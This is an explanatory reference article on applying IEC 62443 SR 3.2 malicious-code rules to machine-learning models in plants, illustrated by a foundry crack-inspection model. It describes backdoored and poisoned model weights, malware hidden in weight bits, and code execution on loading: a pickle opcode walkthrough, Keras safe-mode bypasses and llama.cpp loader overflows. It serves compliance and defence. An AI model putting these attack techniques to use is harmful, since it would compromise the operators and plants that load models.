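# Malicious code protection (IEC 62443 SR 3.2) for machine-learning models

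## What does SR 3.2 require, and what does a learned model consist of?

SR 3.2, "Malicious code protection", is a requirement in IEC 62443, a family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems (the controllers, sensors, operator screens and servers that run factories, power stations and ships). A control system that meets it can prevent, detect, report and mitigate malicious code, such as a virus, and unauthorised software, which is any software the owner has not approved, harmful or not. The requirement was written for conventional programs, but plants now also run machine-learning models, which acquire their behaviour from examples. Models fit the requirement awkwardly because a model file may run code when a program opens it, and a model may also behave harmfully even if its file contains no code.

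The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published SR 3.2 in August 2013 as part of IEC 62443-3-3, which covers a whole control system, while IEC 62443-4-2 covers the individual components that a supplier sells. According to the introduction of part 3-3, which appeared under the series title *Industrial communication networks* (2013), operators were buying inexpensive off-the-shelf networked devices and linking their control systems to other networks, which gave attackers more opportunities. The standard also warns against using office security products in a plant without adapting them.

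IEC 62443 groups its requirements under seven headings: identification and authentication, use control, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability. SR stands for system requirement, and SR 3.2 is the second one under system integrity. Each SR has a base requirement, a rationale, any requirement enhancements (REs), which are additions for higher grades of security, and a list of the requirements for each grade.

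Those grades are the security levels (SLs), which run from 1 to 4 and describe the attacker that a system should withstand. A European draft amendment to part 4-2, CLC/TC 65X's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), defines them for integrity. SL 1 covers casual or coincidental manipulation. At SL 2 the attacker has simple means, low resources and generic skills. At SL 3 the attacker has sophisticated means, moderate resources and skills specific to control systems. At SL 4 the means and skills are the same, but the attacker has extended resources and high motivation.

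### The text of SR 3.2

IEC sells the full text of part 3-3 and offers only the contents list and opening pages for free, so public discussion of SR 3.2 relies on summaries. According to these summaries, the base requirement is that the control system must be able to use mechanisms that prevent, detect, report and mitigate the effects of malicious code or unauthorised software, and to update those mechanisms.

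On an ordinary plant computer, the four verbs correspond to familiar products. Prevention might be an allowlist, where the operating system runs only the programs on the list. Detection uses a scanner that compares files with malware signatures, which are patterns that identify malicious code. Reporting means that an alarm reaches a person or a log. Mitigation means that the scanner quarantines the file or an engineer takes the machine off the network. The requirement includes updating because a list of signatures goes out of date as people write new malware.

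The words "unauthorised software" widen the clause considerably, because they cover software that may be harmless, such as a game that an operator installs on a control-room computer without the owner's approval. A list of approved software is enough to keep the game out, and nobody has to prove bad intent.

The first enhancement requires protection at all entry and exit points, including firewalls, remote-access servers, USB ports and any other place where files or traffic cross the control system's boundary. It applies from SL 2, where Eugene Wypior places it in a comparison of the levels on his personal blog. He attributes it to the support for network intrusion detection introduced at that level. A network sensor would miss a file that a technician carries in on a USB stick, so his account of how a plant meets the enhancement is probably narrower than the enhancement.

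The second enhancement adds central management and reporting, so that staff can configure the protection and see its alarms from one place. Summaries usually put it at SL 3 and SL 4, but free sources document this poorly. An owner who needs the levels for a contract can check them in Annex B of the paid text, which maps every enhancement to its levels.

Shipping has a similar rule, and its text is free. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members certify ships, published it in *Cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment* (2023). It applies to passenger ships on international voyages and cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, among others, if the owner and shipbuilder signed the contract on or after 1 July 2024. *Malicious Code Protection*, by the anonymous blogger skynarciss, summarises the malware item as a duty to prevent, detect and mitigate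 malicious code and unauthorised software, with protection that can be kept up to date and is tested periodically. The blogger warns of an antivirus program that reboots the electronic chart display as the ship approaches port. This would break IACS's general rule that security measures may not reduce the availability of an essential system or cause the loss of its control, monitoring or safety functions.

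Where a normal protection mechanism would do such damage, or does not exist, the supplier can propose a compensating countermeasure, which is a substitute control. IACS requires that the substitute should protect against the same threats, protect equally well, introduce no higher risk, and not be a control that the rule already requires elsewhere. The last condition could be hard to meet for models. A supplier who finds no scanner that works on a model might propose the server's login instead, but on a ship that would not count if another item of the rule already requires the login. Part 3-3 has its own clause on compensating countermeasures.

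### The component clauses

Part 4-2 applies the system requirement to suppliers, and in the current edition their duties depend on the type of component. IEC also charges for this part, so the wording in the table is based on public summaries.

| Clause | Component | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| SAR 3.2 | Software application | The supplier documents at least one malware protection mechanism that is compatible with the application. |
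| EDR 3.2 | Embedded device, such as a programmable controller | The device protects itself against the installation and execution of unauthorised software, unless external controls do so. |
| HDR 3.2 | Host device, such as a server or workstation | The device carries protection that the supplier has qualified, and the supplier documents any special configuration. From SL 2 the device automatically reports the versions of the protection software and files in use (RE 1). |
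| NDR 3.2 | Network device, such as a switch | The device provides protection from malicious code. External measures such as packet filtering may stand in for it. |

All four base duties apply from SL 1. A plant server that runs a model is a host device, and the program that calls the model is a software application, so the same model can come under two clauses. The software application clause is much less demanding, since the supplier only has to write a compatibility statement. If the model runs inside a smart camera, the camera is an embedded device, and the relevant wording is "unauthorised software".

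The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source project that maintains a Linux base for industrial products, interprets these clauses in *iec62443-4-2-FR-3*, which lists all four as requirements that the platform does not itself support. For embedded and host devices, CIP recommends that a trusted source sign all software and that product makers use allowlists and access controls to stop unknown programs and disable automatic mounting of portable storage. A digital signature is cryptographic proof that a file came from the holder of a key and has not changed since it was signed. CIP also takes the version-reporting enhancement to presuppose antivirus software of the kind sold for Windows. In a companion assessment, CIP leaves the allowlist to its users because writing one requires knowledge of their applications.

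The draft amendment would replace the separate chapters for the four kinds of component with a single requirement, CR 3.2. CLC/TC 65X, a committee of the European standards body CENELEC, put it out for enquiry in February 2026 to align part 4-2 with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Under the draft, every component must prevent and detect attempts to install or execute malicious code on it, either directly or through supporting measures (the draft's examples include a firewall that checks packets on their way to the component). The supplier must qualify and document at least one mechanism. Version reporting, now required only of host devices, would apply to every component from SL 2 upward, even where a central scanning service or a gateway provides the protection. The draft also includes instructions for assessors, under which the supplier should provide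 a list of external interfaces and a description of how the component, or something around it, keeps malicious code out.

CLC/TC 65X's draft drops the phrase "unauthorised software" from the clause and leaves "malicious code". An unapproved model file with no code in it was arguably covered by the embedded-device clause, but the case for covering it under the draft is weaker. The draft's guidance still lists integrity violations of "application binaries and data files" as something that detection can catch, and a model file is a data file. The requirement covers attempts to install or execute malicious code, but the acceptance criterion, against which an assessor checks the product, covers only installation. A program can load a model without installing anything. The text of the version-reporting enhancement repeats that criterion word for word and contains nothing about versions, which looks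 like an editing slip.

These details may well change before adoption. The catalogue entry for CLC/TC 65X's amendment still listed it as a draft in June 2026, and the committee proposes giving countries up to 36 months after publication to withdraw conflicting standards. The amendment changes only part 4-2, so SR 3.2, which is in part 3-3, keeps its wording, including the reference to unauthorised software.

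### The parts of a model

Suppose a foundry mounts a camera over a conveyor that carries metal castings. A model on a nearby server scores each photograph for cracks, and a controller pushes the casting off the belt when the score is high. The whole arrangement, which people would call "the model", has several parts, and the usual defences fit some of them much better than others.

The weights are the numbers learned in training, which determine what the model outputs. A training program starts with more or less arbitrary values, runs labelled photographs through the model in batches, and after each batch adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the errors. ResNet-50, a widely used image model, has about 25 million weights, which take up roughly 100 megabytes at four bytes each.

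The computation graph is the ordered list of operations that use the weights. For example, an image model may multiply the pixels by one block of numbers, add another, set any negative results to zero, and pass the output to the next block. Some model files contain both the graph and the weights. Others contain only the weights, and the graph is program code that either belongs to a standard library or is distributed with the model.

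The graph also depends on preprocessing and configuration. Preprocessing may shrink the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and rescale its brightness values to the range used in training. A small text file records that output 0 means "sound" and output 1 means "cracked", and another setting fixes the score at which the controller acts. Anyone who swaps the two labels makes the foundry keep its cracked castings and throw away the good ones, without changing any weights.

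The loader is the program that reads the model file and rebuilds the model in memory. With some formats it only copies numbers into arrays, but with others, notably Python's pickle format, the file is a series of instructions that the loader executes. The model also depends on runtime libraries, such as PyTorch or ONNX Runtime, which carry out the arithmetic, and on the drivers for any graphics processor.

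The loader, the libraries and any code shipped with the model are ordinary programs, and SR 3.2 applies to them as it does to the rest of the plant's software. Weights and configuration are data. The graph falls somewhere between programs and data because it is a list of operations, but those operations usually come from a fixed set.

Plant monitoring tools tend to look at a different layer. *Market Research on IIoT Standard Compliance Monitoring Providers* (Oberhofer, Hornsteiner and Schönig, 2023) surveyed the public material of 15 companies that sell products or advice around IEC 62443. The compliance products watched for unknown software, among other things, and identified it by process ID and device. A process is a running program. If somebody replaces the foundry's model with another one, the same inspection program keeps running on the same server, so this kind of check would not detect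 the change.

### From the hub to the plant server

Few plants train a model from scratch. The foundry's engineer would more likely download a model pretrained on millions of everyday photographs from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face. This download is the first point where malicious code could enter. It may contain a weights file, configuration files and sometimes Python code, and the engineer will usually also fetch runtime libraries from a separate package site. All of this goes onto a training workstation, probably in the office network.

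The engineer then loads the model on that workstation. If the file contains instructions that the loader executes, they run with the engineer's access rights, before the model reaches the conveyor.

The engineer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a few thousand photographs of the foundry's own castings. Anyone who can slip pictures or false labels into that collection has some influence over the weights. Fine-tuning can change nearly every number in the file, so the original publisher's checksum or signature will not match the result, even though nothing improper has happened. The engineer may then convert the model to another format for the plant server and round the weights to fewer digits to make it faster, which produces another new file.

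Someone then moves the file into the control network through a gateway or on a USB stick. This crossing is an entry point under the first enhancement to SR 3.2, and at SL 2 the plant must be able to check for malicious code there. Whether the earlier download also counts depends on where the owner has drawn the boundary of the control system. If the training workstation is outside that boundary, the requirement does not cover the workstation, where the foreign files first arrived and ran.

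The plant server loads the model from its disk each time the inspection program starts, so the file is a constant entry point for anyone who can write to that disk. The model also enters the control network repeatedly, because the engineer retrains it when the lighting changes or the foundry adds a product. The new photographs used for retraining come from the line and leave the network through an exit point.

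### Instructions and numbers

At each of these points, a conventional defence would have to determine whether the file is safe. For a program, this is possible in principle because every instruction has a defined meaning. An analyst with enough time can work out what the program will do, even if its author has tried to disguise it. For example, if a line of code rejects castings with cracks longer than 2 millimetres, the analyst can read that rule directly from the code.

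A very small model can do a similar job with two weights. Let L be the length of a crack and D its depth, both in millimetres, and let the score be

0.8 × L + 0.3 × D − 2

with the rule that the controller rejects the casting when the score is above zero. A crack 3 millimetres long and 1 millimetre deep scores 2.4 + 0.3 − 2 = 0.7, and the casting goes. Now change the first weight from 0.8 to 0.5. The same crack scores 1.5 + 0.3 − 2 = −0.2, and the casting stays on the belt. The operations are the same as before: two multiplications, an addition, a subtraction and a comparison. A scanner that looks for malicious instructions would find none, because there are none.

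A reader can see what happened in the small model because it has only two weights, which act on a length and a depth. The foundry's real model has some 25 million weights, and they act on pixels, which have no individual meaning. An analyst can follow every multiplication and still not learn when the model will pass a cracked casting. If an attacker has trained in a backdoor, a hidden function that acts only when a chosen pattern appears in the input, it also consists of weights. Nobody wrote any of the weights by hand, and the engineer who trained the model could not explain what a particular one is for.

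## Does a tampered model count as malicious code or unauthorised software?

An attacker who retrains the foundry's model to pass cracked castings does the same harm as one who rewrites the inspection program. SR 3.2 plainly covers the rewritten program. Whether it covers the retrained model depends on what "malicious code" and "unauthorised software" mean. Neither the standards' developers, IEC and the International Society of Automation (ISA), nor the bodies that certify products against the standards appear to have published an interpretation of SR 3.2 for learned models.

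The wording allows at least three readings. On the narrow reading, code means executable instructions, so weights are data and are covered by the integrity rules. On the functional reading, malicious code is anything, in any form, that makes the system carry out an attacker's function. On the authorisation reading, a model that the owner has not approved is unauthorised software, regardless of what it does.

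### The narrow reading

The guidance that accompanies SR 3.2 favours reading "malicious code" as programs, which would exclude a model's weights. According to public summaries, its examples are viruses, worms, Trojan horses and spyware, all of which are programs. Its preventive techniques include the No Execute bit and Data Execution Prevention, which stop a computer from running anything stored in memory marked as data. These techniques depend on distinguishing instructions from data, and weights are data because the processor multiplies by them but never executes them.

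IEC also covers information integrity in a separate clause, SR 3.4, which is some evidence that altered information does not count as malicious code under SR 3.2. The evidence is limited because SR 3.4 also covers altered software, so the two clauses overlap on any reading.

A better argument against counting changed weights as malicious code is that a plant stores many other numbers that determine how equipment behaves, such as furnace setpoints, alarm limits and recipes. An intruder who raises a setpoint by 80 degrees can ruin a batch, but nobody calls the new setpoint malicious code. Engineers protect such values with access rights and change records, and they could protect weights in the same way. If a changed weight is malicious code, it is hard to see why a changed setpoint is not, and SR 3.2 would then cover almost every value the plant stores.

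Some model files count as code even under the narrow reading, since a pickle file consists of instructions. Anyone who relies on this reading has to check the file format first.

### The functional reading

Suppose an attacker wants an inspection system to pass any casting with a chalk mark in the corner. The attacker could add one line to a conventional program, which everyone would call malicious code, or train a model to behave the same way. The foundry would ship the same cracked castings in both cases. On the narrow reading, SR 3.2 covers only the added line, so an attacker could avoid the requirement by training the behaviour into a model instead.

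An engineer can also compile a model into an ordinary program with the weights as constants, as some suppliers do for small embedded devices. The backdoor is then part of an executable file, although it behaves as it did before.

The official text closest to this reading is SI-3, "Malicious Code Protection", a control in SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls. In the current revision, as CSF Tools' *SI-3* reproduces it, the discussion says that malicious code in commercial or custom-built software "could include logic bombs, backdoors, and other types of attacks". A logic bomb is code that does nothing until some condition is met, which nearly describes a model whose tampering has no effect until a trigger appears.

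The same discussion covers "situations where malicious code cannot be detected by detection methods or technologies". In those situations, according to the copy on STIGViewer, organisations rely on other controls such as secure coding practices and configuration management. TAMU-CC's *SI-3 Malicious Code Protection*, a Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi policy, keeps an older, blunter wording, in which traditional mechanisms "cannot always detect such code", meaning logic bombs and back doors. Among other safeguards, the policy recommends monitoring to help ensure that software performs only its intended functions, which a backdoored model does not do.

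SI-3 is weaker evidence than it first appears. In conventional software, "backdoor" usually means a hidden way past the login, while in machine learning it means a learned response to a trigger. SI-3 uses the word in a passage about commercial and custom-built software, so it shows that NIST treats hidden functions in programs as malicious code, but not whether NIST treats tampered model weights the same way.

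Intent is a bigger problem for the functional reading, because it makes SR 3.2 depend on whether the model's author meant to cause harm, which the file may not reveal. If the foundry's inspectors used to chalk the good castings and the marks are visible in the training photographs, the model may learn to pass chalked castings without any attacker being involved. Its weights could still resemble those of a model that someone had deliberately backdoored.

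A supplier bound by the functional reading would also have no accepted way to show that it had complied. A neighbouring clause, SR 3.3, requires that the owner be able to verify that security functions work. Public summaries give the example of testing antivirus software with the EICAR file, a harmless file that scanners are designed to flag as a virus. There is no agreed equivalent for a hidden function in a model's weights.

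### The authorisation reading

An owner can apply this reading without understanding the model's weights. The owner computes a hash of each approved model file, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one byte, and keeps the hashes in a list. The server rejects any model whose hash is not on the list, whether the model is backdoored, out of date or sound.

SR 3.2 supports this, since it lists "unauthorised software" alongside "malicious code" as something the control system must deal with. Similarly, the clause for host devices, HDR 3.2, refers to malicious code, but CIP explains it as protection against installing and executing unauthorised software.

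Other official advice treats models much as it treats programs. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page of its project on security controls for AI, the SP 800-53 controls manage risk to AI systems with methods similar to those used for any software. In joint guidance on AI supply chains issued in October 2025, cyber security agencies from eight countries recommend a registry of the model versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved. Such a registry serves as an allowlist if the loader accepts only the versions listed in it.

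A model might not count as software. If its weights are data, an unapproved set of weights is unauthorised data, which SR 3.2 does not mention. The best argument for treating the model as software is that it does a job a program would otherwise do. The foundry could have bought an inspection program with hand-written rules, and its engineers version, install and replace the model just as they would that program. This argument is reasonable, but an assessor need not accept it. It would be even weaker under the European draft amendment, which omits "unauthorised software".

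The authorisation reading also has a drawback, because every retrained model is unauthorised until someone approves it. A foundry that retrains when the lighting changes therefore needs an approval process fast enough to keep up. If the process is too slow, engineers will be tempted to approve models without reviewing them.

### Mobile code and information integrity

Two other clauses of part 3-3 also help protect against malicious code and unauthorised software. One of them, SR 2.4, covers mobile code, which arrives from elsewhere and runs without anyone installing it. The control system must be able to restrict such code, for example by preventing it from running, requiring proof of its origin, limiting its transfer into and out of the system, or monitoring its use. At SL 3 and above, the system must also be able to check the code's integrity before allowing it to run.

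Public summaries of SR 2.4 list PDF and PostScript as mobile code technologies, alongside JavaScript, ActiveX and Flash. IEC included PDF because a PDF can contain a script, even though most don't and most people think of PDFs as documents. Both formats are useful precedents for model files that can contain instructions for their loader.

The draft amendment to part 4-2, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), comes closer still. It defines mobile code as code or script from an external source that "can be executed without explicit installation by the recipient". Its examples include serialised Java objects, which are program objects converted into a stream of bytes for storage or transfer. Pickle does the same for Python objects, so a pickled model would be hard to exclude from the definition.

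Under CENELEC's draft, a component that uses mobile code must be able to control whether the code runs and who may transfer it, and to make execution depend on an integrity check. From SL 2, the component must also be able to require an authenticity check of where the code came from. If the foundry stores its model in a format that holds only numbers, the file contains no mobile code, so SR 2.4 does not apply to it and the assessment can omit that clause.

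SR 3.4, on software and information integrity, requires the control system to be able to detect, record, report and protect against unauthorised changes to software and information in storage. A change is unauthorised if the person or program making it lacks the necessary privileges. At SL 3 and above, the system must also notify people automatically when it finds a discrepancy.

The weights on the plant server's disk and the small configuration file that records which output means "cracked" are information at rest, so SR 3.4 covers them whether or not they are code. CENELEC's draft makes this almost indisputable for components, since its version of the clause refers to "software, configuration and other information at rest". The supplier would have to list what the component does and does not check, and justify each omission in writing, including the weights if they were left out.

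SR 3.4 compares a file with an earlier version that someone accepted as good, so it detects only changes made since then. If the file was already bad when it was accepted, the comparison will not reveal the problem.

### Five cases

The table is this reference's interpretation of the three clauses, and no standards body has endorsed it. The column for the authorisation reading assumes that a model counts as software.

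| Case | SR 3.2, narrow reading | SR 3.2, functional reading | SR 3.2, authorisation reading | SR 2.4, mobile code | SR 3.4, integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file that runs an attacker's command on loading | Yes | Yes | If unapproved | Yes | If someone altered it after approval |
| Backdoored weights in a data-only format | No | Yes | If unapproved | No | If someone altered them after approval |
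| Malware bytes stored in weights | Yes | Only once something runs them | If unapproved | Only once something runs them | If someone altered the weights after approval |
| A harmless but unapproved model | No | No | Yes | Only if the format can carry instructions | If it replaced an approved file without permission |
| An approved model that is merely bad | No | No | No | Only if the format can carry instructions | No |

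SR 3.2 and SR 2.4 both apply to the file that runs a command, regardless of the dispute about weights, because the command would be malicious code even if the file contained no model.

A model has so many weights that an attacker can overwrite the least significant digits of some of them with the bytes of an ordinary virus, often without much effect on the model's accuracy. The bytes are executable instructions, so the narrow reading covers them as soon as they arrive. On the functional reading, they do nothing for the attacker until another program extracts and runs them. NIST's requirements for contractors that handle government information, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.14.02*, support the stricter view that the bytes count on arrival, because they mention malicious code hidden in files by steganography (concealing one message inside another). CENELEC's draft is less helpful, because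 a supplier could argue that copying a file on to a disk neither installs nor executes anything.

The harmless but unapproved model might be a newer version that an engineer copied to the server because it scored better in tests. It falls under SR 3.2 only on the authorisation reading. SR 3.4 also applies if the engineer overwrote the approved file without the right to do so. It may not apply if the engineer had that right but skipped the approval procedure, because SR 3.4 defines an unauthorised change by the privileges of the person who makes it.

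Poor performance alone does not raise the question of malicious code. For example, a model might miss one crack in ten because all its training photographs came from the day shift, and the remedy for that is acceptance testing. The joint guidance from the eight countries treats poor training data as a risk but does not link it to any attack in NIST's taxonomy, because it is not an intentional attack. NIST makes a similar distinction in its preliminary work on controls for AI, described below. It puts minimum performance under a control on quality metrics and expects organisations not to deploy a model that falls short.

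The three readings differ most on backdoored weights, which are also the case that matters most to an owner who downloads a pretrained model.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST has started to work out how its own malicious code control applies to models. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for a series of AI overlays, each a selection of SP 800-53 controls with added guidance for one kind of system. For a workshop in January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of the overlay on predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. One of its two use cases is predictive maintenance, in which a model close to the kind a plant would run analyses sensor data, predicts equipment failures and automates work orders.

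The outline includes draft guidance for SI-3(8), "Detect Unauthorized Commands", which is an enhancement of the malicious code control. It also lists SI-3 itself as a candidate for the overlay, along with SI-7 (software, firmware and information integrity), SR-4 (provenance) and SR-11 (component authenticity). SR in these NIST control numbers stands for supply chain risk management, not IEC's system requirement.

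Under SI-3(8), NIST advises organisations to detect unauthorised activity at every point of access to the model, both in training and in use, because leaked information about a model helps an attacker subvert it. Programs that take in data should check it for system-level commands, much as web applications check for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. A command matters even if it cannot run, because the attacker can learn from the system's response.

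This guidance is about commands, so it fits the narrow reading. Each control in the outline also has an identifier from AI 100-2e2025, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The identifier for SI-3(8), however, is NISTAML.026, a form of model poisoning in which the attacker alters the model itself. NIST apparently sees some connection between malicious code protection and poisoned models, but its draft text gives no method for finding altered weights, and a check for system commands in the sensor data would not find them.

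The same identifier appears under two other controls, where the guidance fits it better. NIST wants organisations to include AI components and models in the baseline configuration, which records what a system should consist of. It also proposes vulnerability scans at deployment and after significant changes to the model or the pipeline that produces it. An organisation that records its approved models and checks for departures from that record does most of what the authorisation reading requires.

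None of this is settled. NIST described the list of controls as incomplete and the worked entries as illustrations of the level of detail. It first planned to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year. In the January outline, it moved the drafts of NISTIR 8605, an overview of the method, and NISTIR 8605A, the predictive AI overlay, to the third quarter, which ended in June. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, still offered only the outline after an update on 20 October 2026.

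That update changed the project's name from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST did not change its earlier documents, so the January outline still has the old name. The new abbreviation is easy to confuse with the SI in SI-3, which stands for system and information integrity.

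The finished overlays would bind only the organisations that choose them, since NIST offers them as a starting point and does not require their use. An IEC 62443 assessor could treat them as evidence of good practice, but not as an authority on what IEC meant.

### Rules that name model poisoning

The joint guidance from the eight countries does not address what counts as code, but its vocabulary is closer to the narrow reading. It describes three separate risks to models. In a serialisation attack, someone adds malicious code to the package in which a model is stored. In model poisoning, someone makes malicious changes to the model, such as adding a backdoor. The third risk is malware hidden in the weights or metadata, which antivirus software may not scan. The guidance uses the term "malicious code" only for the first and third, and its conclusion lists backdoors and malicious code as different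 threats.

They do not treat backdoors as less serious for that reason. Their measures against altered models include hashes and digital signatures, performance tests before and during use, and monitoring of inputs and outputs. Antivirus documentation would include few of these measures.

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, takes a similar approach in its baseline security requirements for AI. Developers who share model components must publish cryptographic hashes so that users can check that the components are authentic. This is an integrity requirement like SR 3.4, and it applies to weights whether or not they count as code.

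The EU AI Act names the attack most explicitly. For high-risk AI systems, Article 15(5) requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks including data poisoning, which manipulates the training data, and model poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of pretrained components used in training. SR 3.2 uses similar verbs, but the Act applies them to the attack rather than to a type of file. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. These duties would probably not apply to the foundry's model unless it also served as a safety component, for instance by stopping the conveyor when a hand came too close.

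These texts weaken the case for the functional reading, because legislators and security agencies that wanted to cover backdoored models explicitly named "model poisoning". IEC did not, and in 2013 it had little reason to. An assessor who reads model poisoning into "malicious code" is therefore adding by interpretation what others chose to write out.

### Writing the reading into a contract

Until IEC or ISA issues an interpretation, the owner and the supplier can agree on a reading themselves, and their choice affects what the supplier has to show. On the narrow reading, a supplier of the foundry's server could qualify and document an antivirus product without ever mentioning the model. On the functional reading, the supplier would have to show that the weights contain no hidden function. On the authorisation reading, the supplier would provide a list of approved model files with their hashes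 and demonstrate that the server rejects anything else.

The authorisation reading is the most useful of the three for a contract, because both sides can test it on the day of delivery. The owner can copy an unapproved model to the server and see whether it loads. The contract should also apply the narrow reading, so that a file that runs an attacker's command is still a violation even if it was approved. The functional reading best describes what the owner is worried about, but a supplier cannot honestly promise to satisfy it without a reliable test for hidden functions.

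For the foundry, this combination would stop an intruder who replaces the approved model with a backdoored one, but not a backdoor that was already in the model downloaded from the hub. The engineer fine-tunes that model, tests it on ordinary castings, approves it and records its hash, so the backdoored file passes every later check.

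## How can loading a model file run an attacker's code?

A program loads a model by turning a stored file back into objects in memory, a process called deserialisation. If the file format allows instructions, an attacker can use them to run commands on the computer of anyone who opens the file.

Pickle, Python's built-in storage format, is the best-documented example. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) traces its popularity to 2018, when PyTorch adopted it as its official model format. It also reports that loading functions in NumPy, Joblib, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo can call pickle internally, so an engineer may use pickle without knowing it.

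### A program for a small machine

A pickle file is a program for the pickle machine, a very simple computer that Python imitates in software. According to comments in the Chromium browser project's copy of Python's source code, the machine carries out each instruction once, from first to last, without loops, conditions or arithmetic. It has a stack, a pile of objects that it adds to and takes from at the top, and a memo, a numbered list of objects that it will need again. When it reaches the stop instruction, the loader returns the object on top of the stack.

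Many instructions only put a number or a piece of text on the stack, or gather several items into a list. A model also contains objects, such as PyTorch's arrays, for which pickle has no special instruction. When Python saves one of these, it can record the name of a function that will rebuild the object, and the function's arguments. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an array saved as the name of a weight-reading function and the name of a file. On loading, the machine imports the function, calls it with the file name and puts the resulting array on the stack.

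Legitimate models need both steps, so Python cannot remove them, but whoever wrote the file chose the function. According to the manual page for Python's *pickle*, the loader by default imports any class or function that it finds in the data. These can come from Python's standard library or any other library on the computer. The standard library has functions that run operating-system commands, delete files and open network connections, all with the access rights of the person who loads the model.

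The six instructions below print the word "crack" and do nothing else. They are in the same order as in a disassembled example from *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules*, an article on a personal website.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the name of Python's print function | Imports the function and puts it on the stack | print |
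| MARK | Adds a marker, to show where the arguments begin | print, marker |
| STRING, with the text "crack" | Adds the text | print, marker, "crack" |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one bundle of arguments and removes the marker | print, ("crack") |
| REDUCE | Takes the bundle and the function off the stack, calls the function with those arguments and adds the result | None |
| STOP | Ends the program and returns the top object | empty |

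The word appears on the screen when REDUCE runs, while the file is still loading. Python's print function returns the empty value None, so the engineer would get that instead of a model and would probably notice. But further instructions in the file can discard the call's result and build a normal model. The engineer would then have a working crack detector and no reason to suspect that anything else had happened.

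A pickle file can use the REDUCE opcode to call any function that already exists in Python, and an attacker rarely needs more. The comments in Python's source code list function calls among the things that the pickle machine lacks, which is true in the sense that a pickle file cannot define its own functions.

A third group of instructions alters existing objects, normally to fill in the lists and tables of the model being built. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these instructions can also change objects outside the model, including tables that Python relies on, so a file can interfere with the program that loads it.

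Pickle stores a function's name, not its code, so a malicious pickle may contain only the name of a legitimate function and a line of text to pass to it, with nothing that resembles a conventional virus. The file may not look like a pickle either. For example, PyTorch can pack one inside a ZIP archive, and Qin and colleagues had to check 13 file extensions to find the models that might contain one.

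An update will not fix this, because it is not a bug. According to comments in Python's source code, its developers stopped claiming with version 2.3, released in 2003, that untrusted pickles were safe to load, because nobody had done the security analysis to support that claim. They warn users on the manual page never to load a pickle that could have come from an untrusted source or been tampered with. A model from a public hub counts as coming from an untrusted source unless the engineer has some reason to trust its publisher.

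### Other code that runs on loading

Keras, a library for building models in layers, offers a Lambda layer for steps that its standard layers do not cover, such as an unusual way of rescaling a photograph. The model's author writes the step as a Python function, and Keras can save the function itself in the model file as bytecode, the compiled form that Python executes. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues note in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) that this bytecode runs when the file is loaded unless something blocks it.

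Since version 2.13, Keras has had a "safe mode", on by default, that blocks these stored functions. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras ignored safe mode without warning when loading HDF5 files, an older format it still reads, even if the user had explicitly requested it. Keras 3.11.3 fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-9905).

The newer .keras format describes the model's layers in JSON, a plain text format that holds no instructions. But Digregorio and colleagues could replace a layer's name with the name of an ordinary Python function, and the loader would import and call that function, the same two steps an attacker uses in pickle. Keras 3.9 fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-1550, by restricting imports to a short list of trusted modules.

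Some repositories on model hubs include Python files. A research group that invents a new kind of layer, for example, has to publish the code for it, because existing libraries don't include the layer and the weights are useless without it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and running models, executes this code if the user enables the trust_remote_code option. The code then runs with the user's access rights, like any other program.

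In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. They identified it by a tag or typical file names, so the count may include some models that would load without it. Nearly two thirds of these repositories held text generators, so a plant looking for an image model may never encounter the option. On PyTorch Hub, a much smaller collection, all 26 repositories depended on their own code.

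The option does what its name suggests, so there is nothing to fix in the usual sense. But using it means trusting a repository whose contents can change. In one scenario from Siddiq and colleagues, an attacker takes over a respected publisher's account and replaces the code. An engineer who read the files last month and left the option on would run the new version at the next download, unless the download was tied to a particular version.

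### Errors in the loader itself

Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores no instructions. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes its layout as a JSON header followed by the raw numbers. The header lists each array's name, type, shape and position, and the loader only has to copy the numbers. GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers, also separates its descriptive data from its numbers.

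An attacker can exploit a faulty loader with a file that contains no instructions. Suppose a file contains some text, preceded by its length. The loader reserves that much memory and copies the text into it. If the stated length is wrong and the loader does not check it, the text may run past the end of the reserved memory and overwrite whatever is next to it. An attacker who controls what is written there may be able to make the program jump to code they chose. Document and image viewers have had errors like this for decades.

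In February 2024, Cisco's security group Talos published several such errors in llama.cpp, the main program for GGUF files. In CVE-2024-23496, the loader added one to the length of a text before reserving memory for it. Computers store a length in a fixed number of digits, so adding one to the largest possible value gives zero, much as a car's odometer rolls over. The loader then reserved almost no memory for a text whose stated length was very large. The developers fixed these errors in early 2024, but a plant that installed llama.cpp before then and never updated it would still have them.

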